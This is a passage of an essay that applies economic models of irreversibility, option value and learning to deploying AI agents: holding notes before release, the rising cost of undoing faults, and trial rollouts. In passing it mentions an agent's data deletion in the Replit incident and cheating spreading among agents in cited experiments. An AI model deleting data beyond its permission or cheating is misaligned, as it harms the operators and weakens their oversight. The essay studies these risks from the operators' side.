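The principle holds only if the loss from delay is held fixed. In Traeger's model, a larger payoff also increases that loss, because the decision-maker discounts the whole payoff. With β at 0.9 and a high payoff of 4, acting now gains 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 over waiting if the news is good, and loses 1 if it is bad. Good and bad news are equally likely, so waiting is better. If the high payoff were 40, acting now would gain 0.1 × 39 = 3.9, so it would be better than waiting. The comparison includes the full loss from bad news but only the part of a possible gain that would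 be lost by waiting.

This makes an action's average value a poor guide to when to take it. Bernanke notes that an investor should sometimes defer a project with an extremely high present value and carry out one that barely makes a profit. Similarly, the purchasing agent's order template could be the most useful thing it writes all month and still be the output that most needs checking before it is used. A reminder to call the supplier is worth much less, but there is little reason to delay it.

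### Release as the irreversible step

To apply the model to an agent, an operator first has to identify the irreversible step. In the model, acting in the first period removes the choice in the second. The employee can safely delete a note until something reads it, so writing the note doesn't remove the choice. The choice starts to disappear when the weekly summary, another agent or a coworker can use the note.

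The choice worth keeping open is usually whether to release an output for reuse. Common memory software releases a note as soon as it is written, because the next search can return it. An operator can separate writing from release with a hold, for example by storing a note about a contract but leaving it out of search results until someone has compared it with the contract. This follows the database rule that a program must wait until a result is final before reading it.

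The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2 percent of the agent's notes on payment terms are wrong. A correct note saves €100 of work, and a wrong one leads to losses of €3,000 once released. An overnight hold reduces the saving from a correct note by 5 percent, because the agent does without it for a day. For now, suppose the check is free and finds every error.

- Releasing the note now is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = €38.
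- Holding it and releasing it only if it is correct is worth 0.95 × 98 = €93.10.
- Holding it and releasing it unchecked is worth 93.10 − 60 = €33.10.

The net present value (NPV) of releasing the note now is €38, so the ordinary rule would be to release it immediately. But the quasi-option value (QOV) is €93.10 − €33.10 = €60, and the simple option value (SOV) is €33.10. Their sum is €93.10, well above €38, so the operator should hold the note.

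In general, let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss from releasing a wrong one, G the gain from a correct one, and d the share of that gain lost during the hold. Releasing now is worth (1 − p)G − pL, and holding for a perfect, free check is worth (1 − d)(1 − p)G. Releasing now is therefore better only if

d(1 − p)G > pL

This is Bernanke's rule again, with the cost of delaying correct outputs on the left side and the expected loss from bad ones on the right. In the example, these are €4.90 and €60. The operator should release the notes immediately only if fewer than about one in 600 is wrong.

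Real checks cost money and miss errors. If an employee spends €10 worth of time checking each note, holding is still worth €83.10, but the lowest error rate that justifies a hold rises to about one note in 200. If the check also misses half the errors, the value of holding falls by another €30, to €53.10, which is still more than €38. The calculation also assumes that a released note can't be removed, although the manufacturer can often remove it at some expense.

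The harm done by a delay depends on the output. Holding a weekly summary overnight does almost no harm if nobody reads it before Monday. Holding an order for a part needed to restart a stopped production line could do more harm than any likely error in the order. An operator who applied the same holding period to everything the agent wrote would handle some outputs badly.

A hold works only if it prevents use. If other agents can open a held note, it has in practice been released, whatever its label, as with the rejected cheats in Vaid's experiments. The agent that wrote the note also still has its misreading in the current conversation and could draft a wrong order from it without searching for the note. Holding the note protects later sessions and other readers, but protecting the supplier relationship that same afternoon requires holding the order itself.

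### When a hold gains nothing

A hold only delays the action if no new information arrives. If the purchasing note waits overnight and nobody looks at it, releasing it in the morning is worth €33.10, which is €4.90 less than releasing it the evening before. However large the uncertainty, QOV is zero for this hold because the operator learns nothing overnight. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance. Bernanke likewise found that uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of an investment unless the uncertainty is likely to shrink soon.

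Waiting for information also has no value if the information couldn't change the choice. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, shows that QOV is zero unless some of the possible news would justify going ahead and some would justify refraining. The formulas for W_L and W_B lead to the same conclusion, because if one action is best for every θ, choosing before or after learning θ gives the same result.

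If Traeger's project cost 1 and paid either 4 or 2, the decision-maker would carry it out in both cases, so learning the payoff would not change the decision. W_L and W_B are therefore both 2β, and QOV is zero. NPV is 2, which is more than 2β, so waiting would only postpone the gain.

Checking an agent's output often has no value for a particular decision because the result wouldn't change it. Suppose a note gives a supplier's delivery time as three days, but the true time could be anywhere from two to four. If the manufacturer would place the same order today for any time in that range, checking the number first wouldn't help with that order. It could help with a later decision, such as when to schedule production, so the operator would have to consider what else might use the note. A reviewer who approves every output also adds nothing to quasi-option value (QOV), however carefully they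 read, because their findings never change what happens.

### What an operator can estimate

An operator may not have good estimates of the error rate, the loss from an error or the loss from delay, all of which the formula requires. Environmental economists have the same trouble, and the OECD chapter found few estimates of quasi-option value in practice. In one study it describes, on tropical forests in Costa Rica, quasi-option value justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. A survey of 158 people on improving water quality at a lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The compensation people implicitly wanted for committing now, without another year to learn more, was over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements. That survey had a small sample and measured a parallel concept, so the two results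 don't establish a typical size for quasi-option value.

An operator doesn't always need precise figures. With the numbers above, holding the purchasing note would still be right if the true loss were only €300, because the expected loss of €6 would exceed the €4.90 cost of delay. But a €10 check would no longer be worth paying for. For outputs this close to break-even, the operator would need better estimates or a cheaper check.

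The conclusions also become less certain when release is a matter of degree. For example, the manufacturer could let the agent use the new template for one small order before the rest. Hanemann found that some of his results need changes when a developer can choose how much land to develop. Graham-Tomasi shows that, in a general model of such choices, the prospect of better information doesn't always justify more caution, and that QOV, defined as a tax, can then be negative. For more caution to be justified, the increase in the value of the information from keeping options open has to outweigh the benefits lost, and this depends on the details of the decision.

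A small order could also provide information, because the supplier's invoice might show that payment was due after 30 days. The model assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, but if the manufacturer could learn the payment terms only by ordering, holding the order would keep it from learning them.

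## When undoing becomes more expensive with time

Someone can usually remove the purchasing note after the agent releases it, though this tends to get harder as other work comes to depend on the note. The case for holding the note overnight assumed that nobody could remove it after release. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls two contradictory objections from the 1970s, when he and John Krutilla argued that irreversibility matters for environmental policy. Some economists replied that everything is irreversible because time doesn't run backward, while others replied that nothing is, because enough money and technique can reverse any decision. Both objections are much weaker if the question is how much money and effort a reversal takes and how much it restores. For example, a government can take down a dam, but the sediment behind it may have permanently changed the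 valley floor.

### The right to undo and the right to act later

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) treats irreversibility as a matter of degree that depends on prices. In its model, a firm buys equipment today. Next period, when it knows more about demand, it can sell some of the equipment, perhaps at a loss, or buy more, perhaps at a higher price. The investment is completely irreversible if the resale price is zero and completely reversible if the resale price equals today's purchase price.

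In finance, a right to sell at a set price is a put option and a right to buy at a set price is a call option. A firm that buys a machine gains a put, since it can now sell the machine. It also gives up a call, since it can no longer wait and buy that machine later. Let b be today's price and N the machine's average value if the firm could never sell it or buy another. Let P and C be the average values of the put and the call. The firm should buy now if

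N + P − C > b

Suppose a machine costs 10 and will be worth either 16 or 2 next year, with equal probability (these numbers are invented and ignore interest). Its expected value is 9, so by an ordinary calculation it isn't worth buying.

- If the firm can resell the machine for 6, the put gains it 4 in the bad case, so P is 2. The total is 11, and the firm should buy.
- If it could also buy the machine next year for 12, the call would gain it 4 in the good case, so C is 2. The total falls to 9, and the firm should wait.
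- If next year's price is 15 instead, C is only 0.5. The total is 10.5, and the firm should buy now.

Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify waiting. A firm that can neither sell the machine nor buy it later has no options to weigh and should compare N with b. Waiting is valuable because the firm can still buy later. If a supplier's quote expires at midnight, the manufacturer gains nothing by holding the order until morning, even if it could never cancel the order. If the quote stays open for a month, sending the order today gives up a call that may be worth a lot. An operator who considers only the put, by asking whether an action can be undone, overlooks the value of being able to take the action later.

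Greater uncertainty makes both options more valuable, so it can either encourage or discourage investment. Abel and colleagues also extend Bernanke's bad news principle. A firm that can resell will do so once conditions are bad enough, and how much worse they get doesn't matter. Likewise, once conditions are good enough for the firm to buy more, how much better they get doesn't matter. They call this the "Goldilocks principle", because only news that is neither too hot nor too cold affects the decision. By the same logic, if an operator can remove a faulty note for €40, whether the note would otherwise cost €3,000 or €30,000 matters only if the removal might fail or come too late.

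The resale price may also be lowest when the firm most wants to sell. Abel and colleagues give the example of a steelmaker, which will want to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed and nobody else wants to pay much for one. Something similar probably happens with stored outputs. People often discover a bad note because something built on it has gone wrong, and a note is harder to remove once other work depends on it. If so, removing the notes that need it takes more work than the average for all notes.

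### Pricing a fault day by day

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. An action gains 10 and is faulty with probability 0.2. A fault that nobody corrects costs 100. Undoing it after d days costs

c(d) = 5 + 4 × 2^d

The 5 pays for removing the original output. The rest pays for repairing derived artifacts at 4 each, starting with one artifact and doubling every day. For now, assume that the fault does no harm until someone discovers it. The operator then chooses the cheaper of undoing it and living with it. Before the action, the ability to undo is worth

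0.2 × max{100 − c(d), 0}

and the action as a whole is worth

10 − 0.2 × min{100, c(d)}

| Day of discovery | Cost of undoing | Value of being able to undo | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 13 | 17.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 21 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 37 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 69 | 6.2 | −3.8 |
| 5 | 133 | 0 | −10 |

If the operator discovers faults by day 3, the agent should take the action. If the operator discovers them on day 4, the agent shouldn't take it, although undoing a fault is still worthwhile then because it means losing 69 instead of 100. By day 5, undoing a fault loses more than leaving it. More precisely, the action stops being worthwhile at about 3.5 days, and undoing stops being worthwhile at about 4.6. An operator who discovers faults between those times can be right to repair every one of them and still be wrong to let the agent act. A record of successful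 repairs is therefore not enough to justify an agent's freedom to act.

A better repair tool that halves the work of repairing each artifact delays the first deadline by only one day, to 4.5 days, because the number of artifacts doubles in that day. Slowing the growth from 100 to 50 percent a day extends the deadline to about six days.

The average detection delay, or mean time between a mistaken output and its discovery, can also be misleading. If people discover every mistake on day 3, the action is worth 2.6. If they discover half on day 1 and half on day 5, the average delay is still three days, but the action is worth (7.4 − 10)/2 = −1.3, because the late discoveries reduce the value more than the early ones increase it. An operator therefore needs to know how the delays are distributed, which requires evidence about how people and monitors find mistakes.

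Daily doubling is only an assumption. The work of replaying a single session grows linearly, by one step for each step the agent takes. In Vaid's networks of agents, cheating grew by only about 40 percent a round before it stopped. Growth also has to slow eventually, because a company has a limited number of files and people. The doubling formula best describes the early period, when several readers each produce something that others read.

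The assumption that no harm occurs before discovery is harder to defend. Suppose instead that the loss of 100 builds up by 10 a day, and that undoing the fault prevents only the remaining loss. The action is then worth 1.8 if the fault is discovered on day 2 and −3.4 if it is discovered on day 3, so the last whole day on which discovery leaves the action worthwhile moves from day 3 to day 2. Undoing the fault is still worth 6.6 on day 3, but it is worth nothing on day 4 because it would cost 69 to prevent the remaining loss of 60.

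Harm can also occur all at once. If the entire loss occurs when the agent sends an order on day 2, undoing the note on day 3 prevents none of it, however easy that is. For outputs that lead to outside commitments, the date of the first commitment may matter more than the number of derived artifacts.

### Reversing sooner, on weaker evidence

*Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) examines investments whose cost of undoing changes over time. In one example, a firm can buy a unit of capital for 3 and resell it for 1. If both prices stay fixed, the firm should buy when an index of demand rises to 6.58 and sell only when it falls to 0.098. If the resale price falls by 20 percent a year, the firm should initially sell when the index falls to 0.246, about two and a half times the threshold under fixed prices. A firm that knows its exit is getting more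 expensive should leave before conditions get as bad. Once the resale price has fallen a long way, selling brings in little, and the firm should hold on through worse conditions.

The threshold for buying rises only from about 6.6 to 6.7. Dixit and Pindyck explain that demand high enough to justify buying is unlikely to fall to the selling point in any reasonable time, so the price at that point has little influence. This part of the result doesn't carry over to the day-by-day example, where one action in five is faulty and the cost of undoing a faulty action within days determines whether acting is worthwhile.

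The advice to reverse sooner does carry over. Suppose that on day 2 an employee suspects a fault and could find out for certain by day 3. Undoing costs 21 on day 2 and 37 on day 3, so undoing at once is better if the probability of a fault is above 21/37, or 57 percent. If undoing a correct output also threw away its gain of 10, the threshold would be 66 percent. If undoing cost 21 on both days, waiting would be better however strong the suspicion, because the employee might learn that there was nothing to undo.

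Taking the output out of use while someone checks it may be better than either choice. MemoRepair does this before it rebuilds anything. As long as nobody can build on the withdrawn output or on anything already derived from it, the cost stays at 21 while the employee looks for the answer. The company then loses only a day's use of an output that may be correct.

The operator needs to know how long they can put this off. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) answer a similar question for pollution in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. They call a period critical if an authority that fails to act then could never expect later action to be worthwhile, whatever it learned in the meantime. Their test is economic, not technical. A town could convert a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but the test is whether that would ever be worth doing. In the day-by-day example, day 4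 is critical. The operator can still undo the fault on day 5, but doing so would cost 133 to avoid a loss of 100.

In a critical period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting, because anyone who hasn't acted won't be able to use the information. In earlier periods, it can strengthen or weaken the case. "We'll know more tomorrow" may therefore be a good reason to leave a suspect output alone on day 1, but not on day 4. This argument depends on the precaution being reversible. An operator can restore a withdrawn summary that turns out to be correct, but not one it deleted without keeping a copy.

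Fisher and Hanemann also describe hysteresis, in which a system doesn't retrace its path when the cause of the damage goes away. Trout may not return to a lake after the pollution stops, because a less desirable fish has taken their place. Similarly, once a supplier has become used to advance payment, the manufacturer might have to negotiate to get back the terms it had before the first order.

### Stocks that shrink slowly

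The cost of undoing can depend on how much has accumulated and not on how many days have passed. A note that nobody reads for a month is as cheap to remove as on the first day, while a popular one may become expensive in an afternoon. Economists who study climate policy have worked out when this kind of accumulation justifies extra caution. In a simple version of their models, the stock of a pollutant changes from one period to the next according to

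M₂ = (1 − δ)M₁ + E₂, with E₂ ≥ 0

where M₁ and M₂ are the stocks in the two periods, δ is the share that decays naturally, and E₂ is new emissions. The condition E₂ ≥ 0 is the source of irreversibility, because nobody can emit a negative amount to correct an earlier excess.

Suppose the stock of greenhouse gas is 100 and 10 percent of it decays. Next period's stock can't be less than 90. If bad news then makes 95 the best level, society can reach it by emitting 5, so its earlier emissions haven't ruled out the choice it wants. If the news makes 60 the best level, society can't get below 90 and would have been better off emitting less before. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) gives a sufficient condition for the prospect of learning to justify lower emissions now. In Fisher's account, the condition is that the constraint preventing emissions from going below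 zero would already be binding without any learning. When Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical climate model, they found that the prospect of better information justified less abatement now for most of the values they tried.

A large stock of derived artifacts is therefore not in itself a reason for extra caution. If an operator learns that its agent's summaries are somewhat too long, it can have the agent write shorter ones and let the old ones go out of use, so the existing stock does little to restrict it. If the operator learns instead that one source has corrupted every summary written from that source, it will want none of those summaries in use, and normal turnover won't remove them quickly. The operator can delete artifacts, which is something like negative emissions, but this requires the repair work already described.

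Expiry dates are one way to make errors decay faster, but they can fail if the agent keeps copying the errors. Suppose 10 percent of the items that repeat an error expire each week, and for every 100 that remain, the agent writes 20 new ones that repeat it. The number of items with the error still grows by 8 percent a week (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If every item derived from another had to expire no later than its source, the error would be gone from the agent's store by a known date, though the operator would have to rebuild anything it needed to keep.

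A single average rate of decay can also lead people to underestimate how long some effects last. The standard version of DICE, an economic model of climate change, assumed one rate for carbon dioxide, which implied that its concentration would return to today's level within a few hundred years. Fisher reports a calculation by natural scientists that put it at well over twice today's level after a thousand years. The surface of the ocean mixes with the air within decades, but with the deep ocean much more slowly. Errors in an agent's memory could also disappear at different rates. People may correct the notes they use every day within a week, while copies in an archive or in a trained model last for years.

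### Prevention can be hard to take back too

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers that spending on pollution control can also be irreversible. Society may want to emit less today in case the damage turns out to be severe and lasting, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control in case the damage turns out to be mild and the equipment is wasted. Fisher recounts that Kolstad then ran simulations based on DICE, in which only the risk of wasted equipment had a significant effect. Negative emissions were never optimal later, because investing slightly more in pollution control at that point could make up for investing too little at the start.

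In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls the two sides sunk costs and "sunk benefits". Society can't recover money spent on pollution control, but it keeps the benefit of the damage avoided. In his model, the harm per unit of pollution fluctuates, and society should adopt a costly policy only when the harm exceeds the ordinary break-even level by a factor of the same form, m/(m − 1), as in the investment rule.

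Some spending on checks of an agent's outputs is sunk, and some can be stopped. An operator that pays a reviewer by the hour can stop at any time, so little of the cost is sunk beyond the hours already worked. A year's contract with a review firm is mostly sunk once signed, even if the payments are monthly, because Pindyck counts a commitment to future spending as a sunk cost. An operator that doesn't yet know how often its agent makes mistakes therefore has a reason to start with checks it can stop, and to wait for some results before building a permanent approval system.

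This reasoning applies to some precautions more than others. A company can wait until next month to hire reviewers and have them check that month's outputs, but it can't wait until then to record which inputs the agent used today. In Abel and colleagues' terms, postponing review preserves a call option, but the option to record today's provenance expires today. Provenance records also become more useful as the stock grows, so they seem a better candidate for early spending than most checks.

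Later climate models gave the stock of gas more weight than Kolstad's simulations did. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999), Narain and Fisher allowed the probability of a catastrophe to increase with the amount of gas in the atmosphere. They found that the accumulation of gas affected the best policy more than the irreversibility of spending on prevention did. In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (2009), Pommeret and Prieur found that the balance between the two irreversibilities depends on the cost of prevention. If prevention is cheap, society can pollute more now than it would without either irreversibility, because it can adopt a policy later, but if prevention is expensive, society should pollute less. With the values they considered realistic, the best level of pollution was lower than in a model that ignored both irreversibilities.

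Agents fit the models in which risk grows with the stock, because a wrong payment term is more likely to reach an order if twenty documents repeat it than if one does. The case for early prevention is therefore stronger than in Kolstad's simulations. The comparison is limited, though, because an operator can delete files and can often get answers within weeks, while climate scientists may need decades.

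### Outputs that other people adapt to

An output can become hard to reverse even if it contains no error. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, small, random events can lock an economy into one of them, even if it isn't the best. He also showed that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to change the outcome. *Path Dependence* uses the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, so a small early lead tends to grow.

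Suppose half the buyers at the manufacturer prefer order template A and half prefer template B. Each buyer gets a benefit of 5 from using their preferred template, plus 1 for every colleague who already uses the same template they do. Once A has six more users than B, even buyers who prefer B will choose A. Which template first gains that lead may depend on who happens to place orders in the first week. If six purchasing agents start with A because one of them wrote it, A has a six-user lead before any employee chooses.

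Deleting template A would take a second, and a provenance graph might show that nothing else needed repair. Getting everyone to change at the same time would be harder. Advance payment could become hard to undo in the same way if the accounts department set up a weekly transfer and the supplier planned its purchases around the money. Neither arrangement is a derived artifact that the agent's software could rebuild.

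Early outputs may therefore deserve more attention than later ones of the same kind. Arthur notes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small events do not always average out. An operator who reviewed a random sample of a hundred templates might correctly conclude that a typical template has little effect, and still miss the one that all later templates were based on.

The term "lock-in" is easy to overuse. A FindLaw reference article limits it to cases in which a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching isn't expensive. On that definition, a company isn't locked in if it keeps a mediocre template because retraining everyone would cost more than the improvement is worth. It is making the right choice, like the operator who leaves a fault alone on day 5. But the company might have chosen differently at the start, when a short comparison of the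 two templates would have taken almost no effort.

### Not knowing whether an undo will work

In the cases so far, the operator knew what an undo would take and that it would work. Often, though, nobody knows beforehand whether a step is reversible. The economist W. Kip Viscusi studied environmental choices with this uncertainty in 1985. Agent operators face it too, as in the Replit deletion and with some of the undo commands that Waghmare and Sufi tested.

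The day-by-day example can include this uncertainty. Suppose people discover faults on day 3 and an attempt to undo one costs 37 whether or not it succeeds. Let r be the probability that it succeeds. If it fails, the company also bears the loss of 100. As long as an attempt is worth making, the action is worth

10 − 0.2 × [37 + 100(1 − r)] = 2.6 − 20(1 − r)

This is positive only if r is above 87 percent. Once a fault has occurred, attempting recovery is worthwhile if r is above 37 percent. A recovery tool that works half the time can therefore be well worth using after a fault but far too unreliable to justify letting the agent act in the first place. If the fault is discovered on day 1, the agent could act if r were above 63 percent, so fast detection makes up for some of the tool's unreliability.

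Testing the undo in advance can be valuable for the same reason that checking an output can. Suppose the operator thinks a recovery tool has an 80 percent chance of working in every case and a 20 percent chance of never working. Without a test, the action is worth 2.6 − 4 = −1.4, so the operator should forbid it. With a test, the operator allows the action only if the tool works, which is worth 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.08 on average. The test is therefore worth up to 2.08 to the operator, and more if the agent takes the same kind of action many times, since one result can inform all of them.

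The test has to resemble the repair the company will need. Suppose removing the error from each artifact works 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. On day 3 there are eight artifacts, and all eight removals succeed only 85 percent of the time, just below the required 87 percent. Testing the tool on a fresh note with a single summary would therefore give an operator good reason to trust it on the first day but not on the third.

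## Where the information comes from, and how late it arrives

An operator can test a recovery tool on a copy of the data, but some facts about an agent's output emerge only in real use. An employee can compare the purchasing note with the contract without sending anything, but someone has to send an order to find out whether the supplier's software accepts the new format. Economists call information exogenous if it arrives regardless of what the decision-maker does, and endogenous if it depends on the decision.

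The calculations of quasi-option value assumed that information arrives regardless of what decision-makers do. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can disappear if decision-makers can learn more only by making an irreversible commitment, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

### A trial before full release

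Both sources are often available. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) models an owner who can develop any share of a natural area now. Information may arrive by itself, and developing a larger share makes it more likely to arrive. The waiting value is what the owner gains from the chance that information arrives by itself. The testing value is the further gain from also being able to learn by developing.

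The same model fits a batch of orders (the numbers here are invented). Suppose the purchasing agent has drafted 100 orders from a new template, and there is a 20 percent chance that the template contains an error that would lose €100 per order. Holding an order for a week costs €8. There is a 50 percent chance that the company will learn during that week whether the template is faulty, perhaps from a supplier's monthly statement. Each order it sends now raises that chance by half a percentage point. If it learns nothing, it sends the remaining orders anyway, because a longer delay would cost too much. Compared with sending everything at once, sending s orders now gains

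(100 − s) × [20 × (0.5 + 0.005s) − 8]

The bracket is the value of holding one order, and 20 is the expected loss in euros that good information would avoid.

| Cost of holding an order | Send all now | Hold all | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8 | €0 | €200 | €360 (send 40) |
| €12 | €0 | −€200 | €160 (send 60) |

At €8 the waiting value is €200 and the testing value is another €160. Because it can learn from a trial, the company sends 40 orders that it would otherwise have held. At €12 the waiting value is zero, since holding everything would lose money, but the testing value is again €160. Here the trial makes the company more cautious, because it would otherwise have sent all 100 orders. Attanasi and Montesano emphasize this second effect, which is easy to miss if one thinks of a trial only as a partial release.

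They also conclude that a higher chance of outside information always raises the testing value. Their formulas support this only when the owner would otherwise develop everything. At €12, raising the chance of outside information from 30 to 50 percent increases the testing value from €40 to €160. At €8, raising it from 45 to 50 percent lowers the testing value from about €203 to €160, because waiting alone already gains more.

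The best size of a trial depends on how much each order reveals. Freeman assumed in 1984 that any amount of development would reveal everything, in which case the smallest possible trial is best. If one order revealed everything, the company should send one and hold 99, for a gain of €1,188 at a holding cost of €8. Payment terms are close to this case, because one invoice might reveal them. Finding an error that affects one order in fifty would take a larger trial.

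A small trial also has to keep the harm small. A supplier learns from a single order that the company will pay in advance, so in that respect one order does nearly as much damage as six. The company could run the trial with a supplier it rarely uses, if that supplier's response would help predict how the others would respond.

### Two models of AI adoption

Economists who ask how fast society should adopt AI have reached different answers, largely because they assume different sources of information.

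Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted. A sector should adopt when

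gain from using the technology now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and L is the lasting loss if it couldn't. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in the model. If η were zero, the right side would be zero too, and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

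In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the adopting sectors would be stuck. Twenty years without a disaster lower μ to about 8 percent, and forty lower it to about 3 percent. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In the version published in 2024, they describe the best path as "gradual and typically convex", meaning that it usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

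Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm surfaces through use. There are two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a damage d that is larger than b. If society adopts a share x in the first period and AI is harmful, the probability of finding out is x. Full adoption is therefore certain to reveal the truth. If society can then reverse it, full adoption is worth

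b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where μ is the probability of harm and β discounts the second period. The last term counts only the harmless case, since society drops a harmful AI after the first period.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers may discover the harm without any adoption. The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period, using his payoffs in an invented case where b = 1, d = 4, β = 0.9 and a laboratory detects half of all harms.

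| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, beliefs and irreversibility are the same in the third and fifth columns of results, but society should adopt 69 percent if it learns by use and nothing yet if it learns in a laboratory. In the middle row, a society that would reject AI if no learning were possible should adopt nearly half of it to find out more, even if adoption is irreversible. Gans's result that learning favors faster adoption is strongest when adoption is reversible, and in that case it holds in all three rows.

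Acemoglu and Lensman say they kept learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, but add that people can recognize many misuses before a full rollout. They also accept that early adoption might help society learn or might increase the risk. So their model and Gans's conflict less than their conclusions do. Gans also finds that society should delay adoption when learning happens in the lab and adoption is irreversible.

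The right assumption depends on the question. Gans expects lab learning to work when the process under study behaves the same way in real use, as with building materials, and to work less well when people change their behavior in response to AI. An operator of agents faces both kinds of question. Checking a stored payment term against a contract is lab learning, but the operator can probably learn only from real use whether buyers will stop reading the contracts once the agent summarizes them.

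### Reversal in name only

Gans treats adoption as either completely reversible or completely irreversible. An operator who can switch off an agent in a second may think the reversible case applies, but the agent's summaries, templates and orders remain after it is switched off.

A small extension of Gans's formula shows what this mistake costs. Let k be the share of the harm that stops after the first period. Full adoption is then worth

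b − μd + β[(1 − μ)b − μ(1 − k)(d − b)]

With a 35 percent probability of harm and the other numbers unchanged, full adoption is worth 0.185 if k is 1 and −0.76 if k is 0. It breaks even when k is about 0.80. An operator who wrongly believes that adoption is reversible would adopt everything and expect a small gain, when adopting nothing would be much better. At a 20 percent probability of harm, the same mistake lowers the value only from 0.43 to 0.38. An operator therefore loses the most from a false belief in reversibility when they already have serious doubts about the agent and let it act only because of that belief.

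The share k depends on detection as well as recovery, because harm that nobody notices continues just like harm that nobody can undo. If people notice 90 percent of harms and can then reverse 85 percent of the adoption, k is about 0.77, which is slightly too low even though neither percentage would look alarming by itself.

Reversal also requires an available alternative. Gans recommends public support for AI designs that the market neglects, because the dominant design may be too far ahead to replace by the time harm becomes apparent. The manufacturer could similarly keep a few employees who can still place orders by hand.

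### When better information favors flexibility

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when the prospect of better information justifies more caution. For an irreversible yes-or-no choice, expecting better information later never turns a decision to wait into a decision to act. When the decision-maker chooses an amount, that prospect may or may not justify more caution, depending on the problem.

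Let x be the amount chosen first, and let J(x, π) be the best expected payoff once new information has led to the probabilities π. Epstein's theorem concerns the marginal value of x, which is how much J rises when x rises slightly. If this marginal value is a convex function of π, better information never lowers the best x, and if it is concave, better information never raises it. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. This is because better information spreads the later probabilities further around the same average, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function never lowers its average.

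In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways and can pave more later but never restore a farm. An extra hectare of farmland adds nothing later if the planner learns that highways are the better use, because it will be paved, but it has positive value if farms are the better use. Its marginal value is the larger of zero and a straight line, a convex function, so the planner should keep more farmland when expecting better information. For similar reasons, a producer who can buy equipment cheaply now or at a higher price later should order less now.

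The savings example is different because better information can favor either saving or spending. Saving looks like the flexible choice, since money spent today is gone. Better information about investment returns makes savings more useful, but it also makes the saver better off later, which reduces the need to save. A saver with constant relative risk aversion (a standard measure of dislike of risk) should respond to better information by saving more if that measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

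Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, found a different condition for problems like the farmland one. As Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) restate it in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, better information favors flexibility if the total payoff has a single peak, meaning it rises up to one best amount and falls beyond it. Freixas and Laffont argued that this condition was necessary, and gave an example with several peaks in which better information led to less flexibility. Narain and colleagues changed the example slightly and found that better information favored flexibility even though the payoff still had more than one peak, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They think most plausible payoffs meet it.

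In the original example, the value of information fell over part of the range as flexibility increased, and this can also happen in ordinary decisions. Suppose a company has a template that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Using it gains 10 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while dropping it has a payoff of zero. Knowing first whether the template is right raises the expected payoff from 0 to 5. Now add a third option, in which an employee checks every order, with a payoff of 6 either way. Knowing whether the template is right now raises the expected payoff only from 6 to 8, so the extra option has reduced the value of information from 5 to 2. *Flexibility and Information* (2022) proves that a new option always makes information more valuable only if it is never better than the existing options or replaces at most one of them. Here, checking every order replaces both dropping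 the template and some uses of the template without checks.

Irreversibility in these models usually means a hard limit, such as the assumption that paved land cannot be unpaved. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) replaces the limit with adjustment costs that rise smoothly, and finds that the prospect of better information may then no longer favor flexibility. In its version of Arrow and Fisher's forest, the result depends on how the curvature of those costs changes, which few operators could estimate. An agent's internal outputs usually have adjustment costs of this kind, while a settled payment is closer to a hard limit. The prospect of better information is therefore a sound reason to hold a payment, provided that the delay costs less than the information is worth, but a weaker reason to reduce the number of summaries an agent may write.

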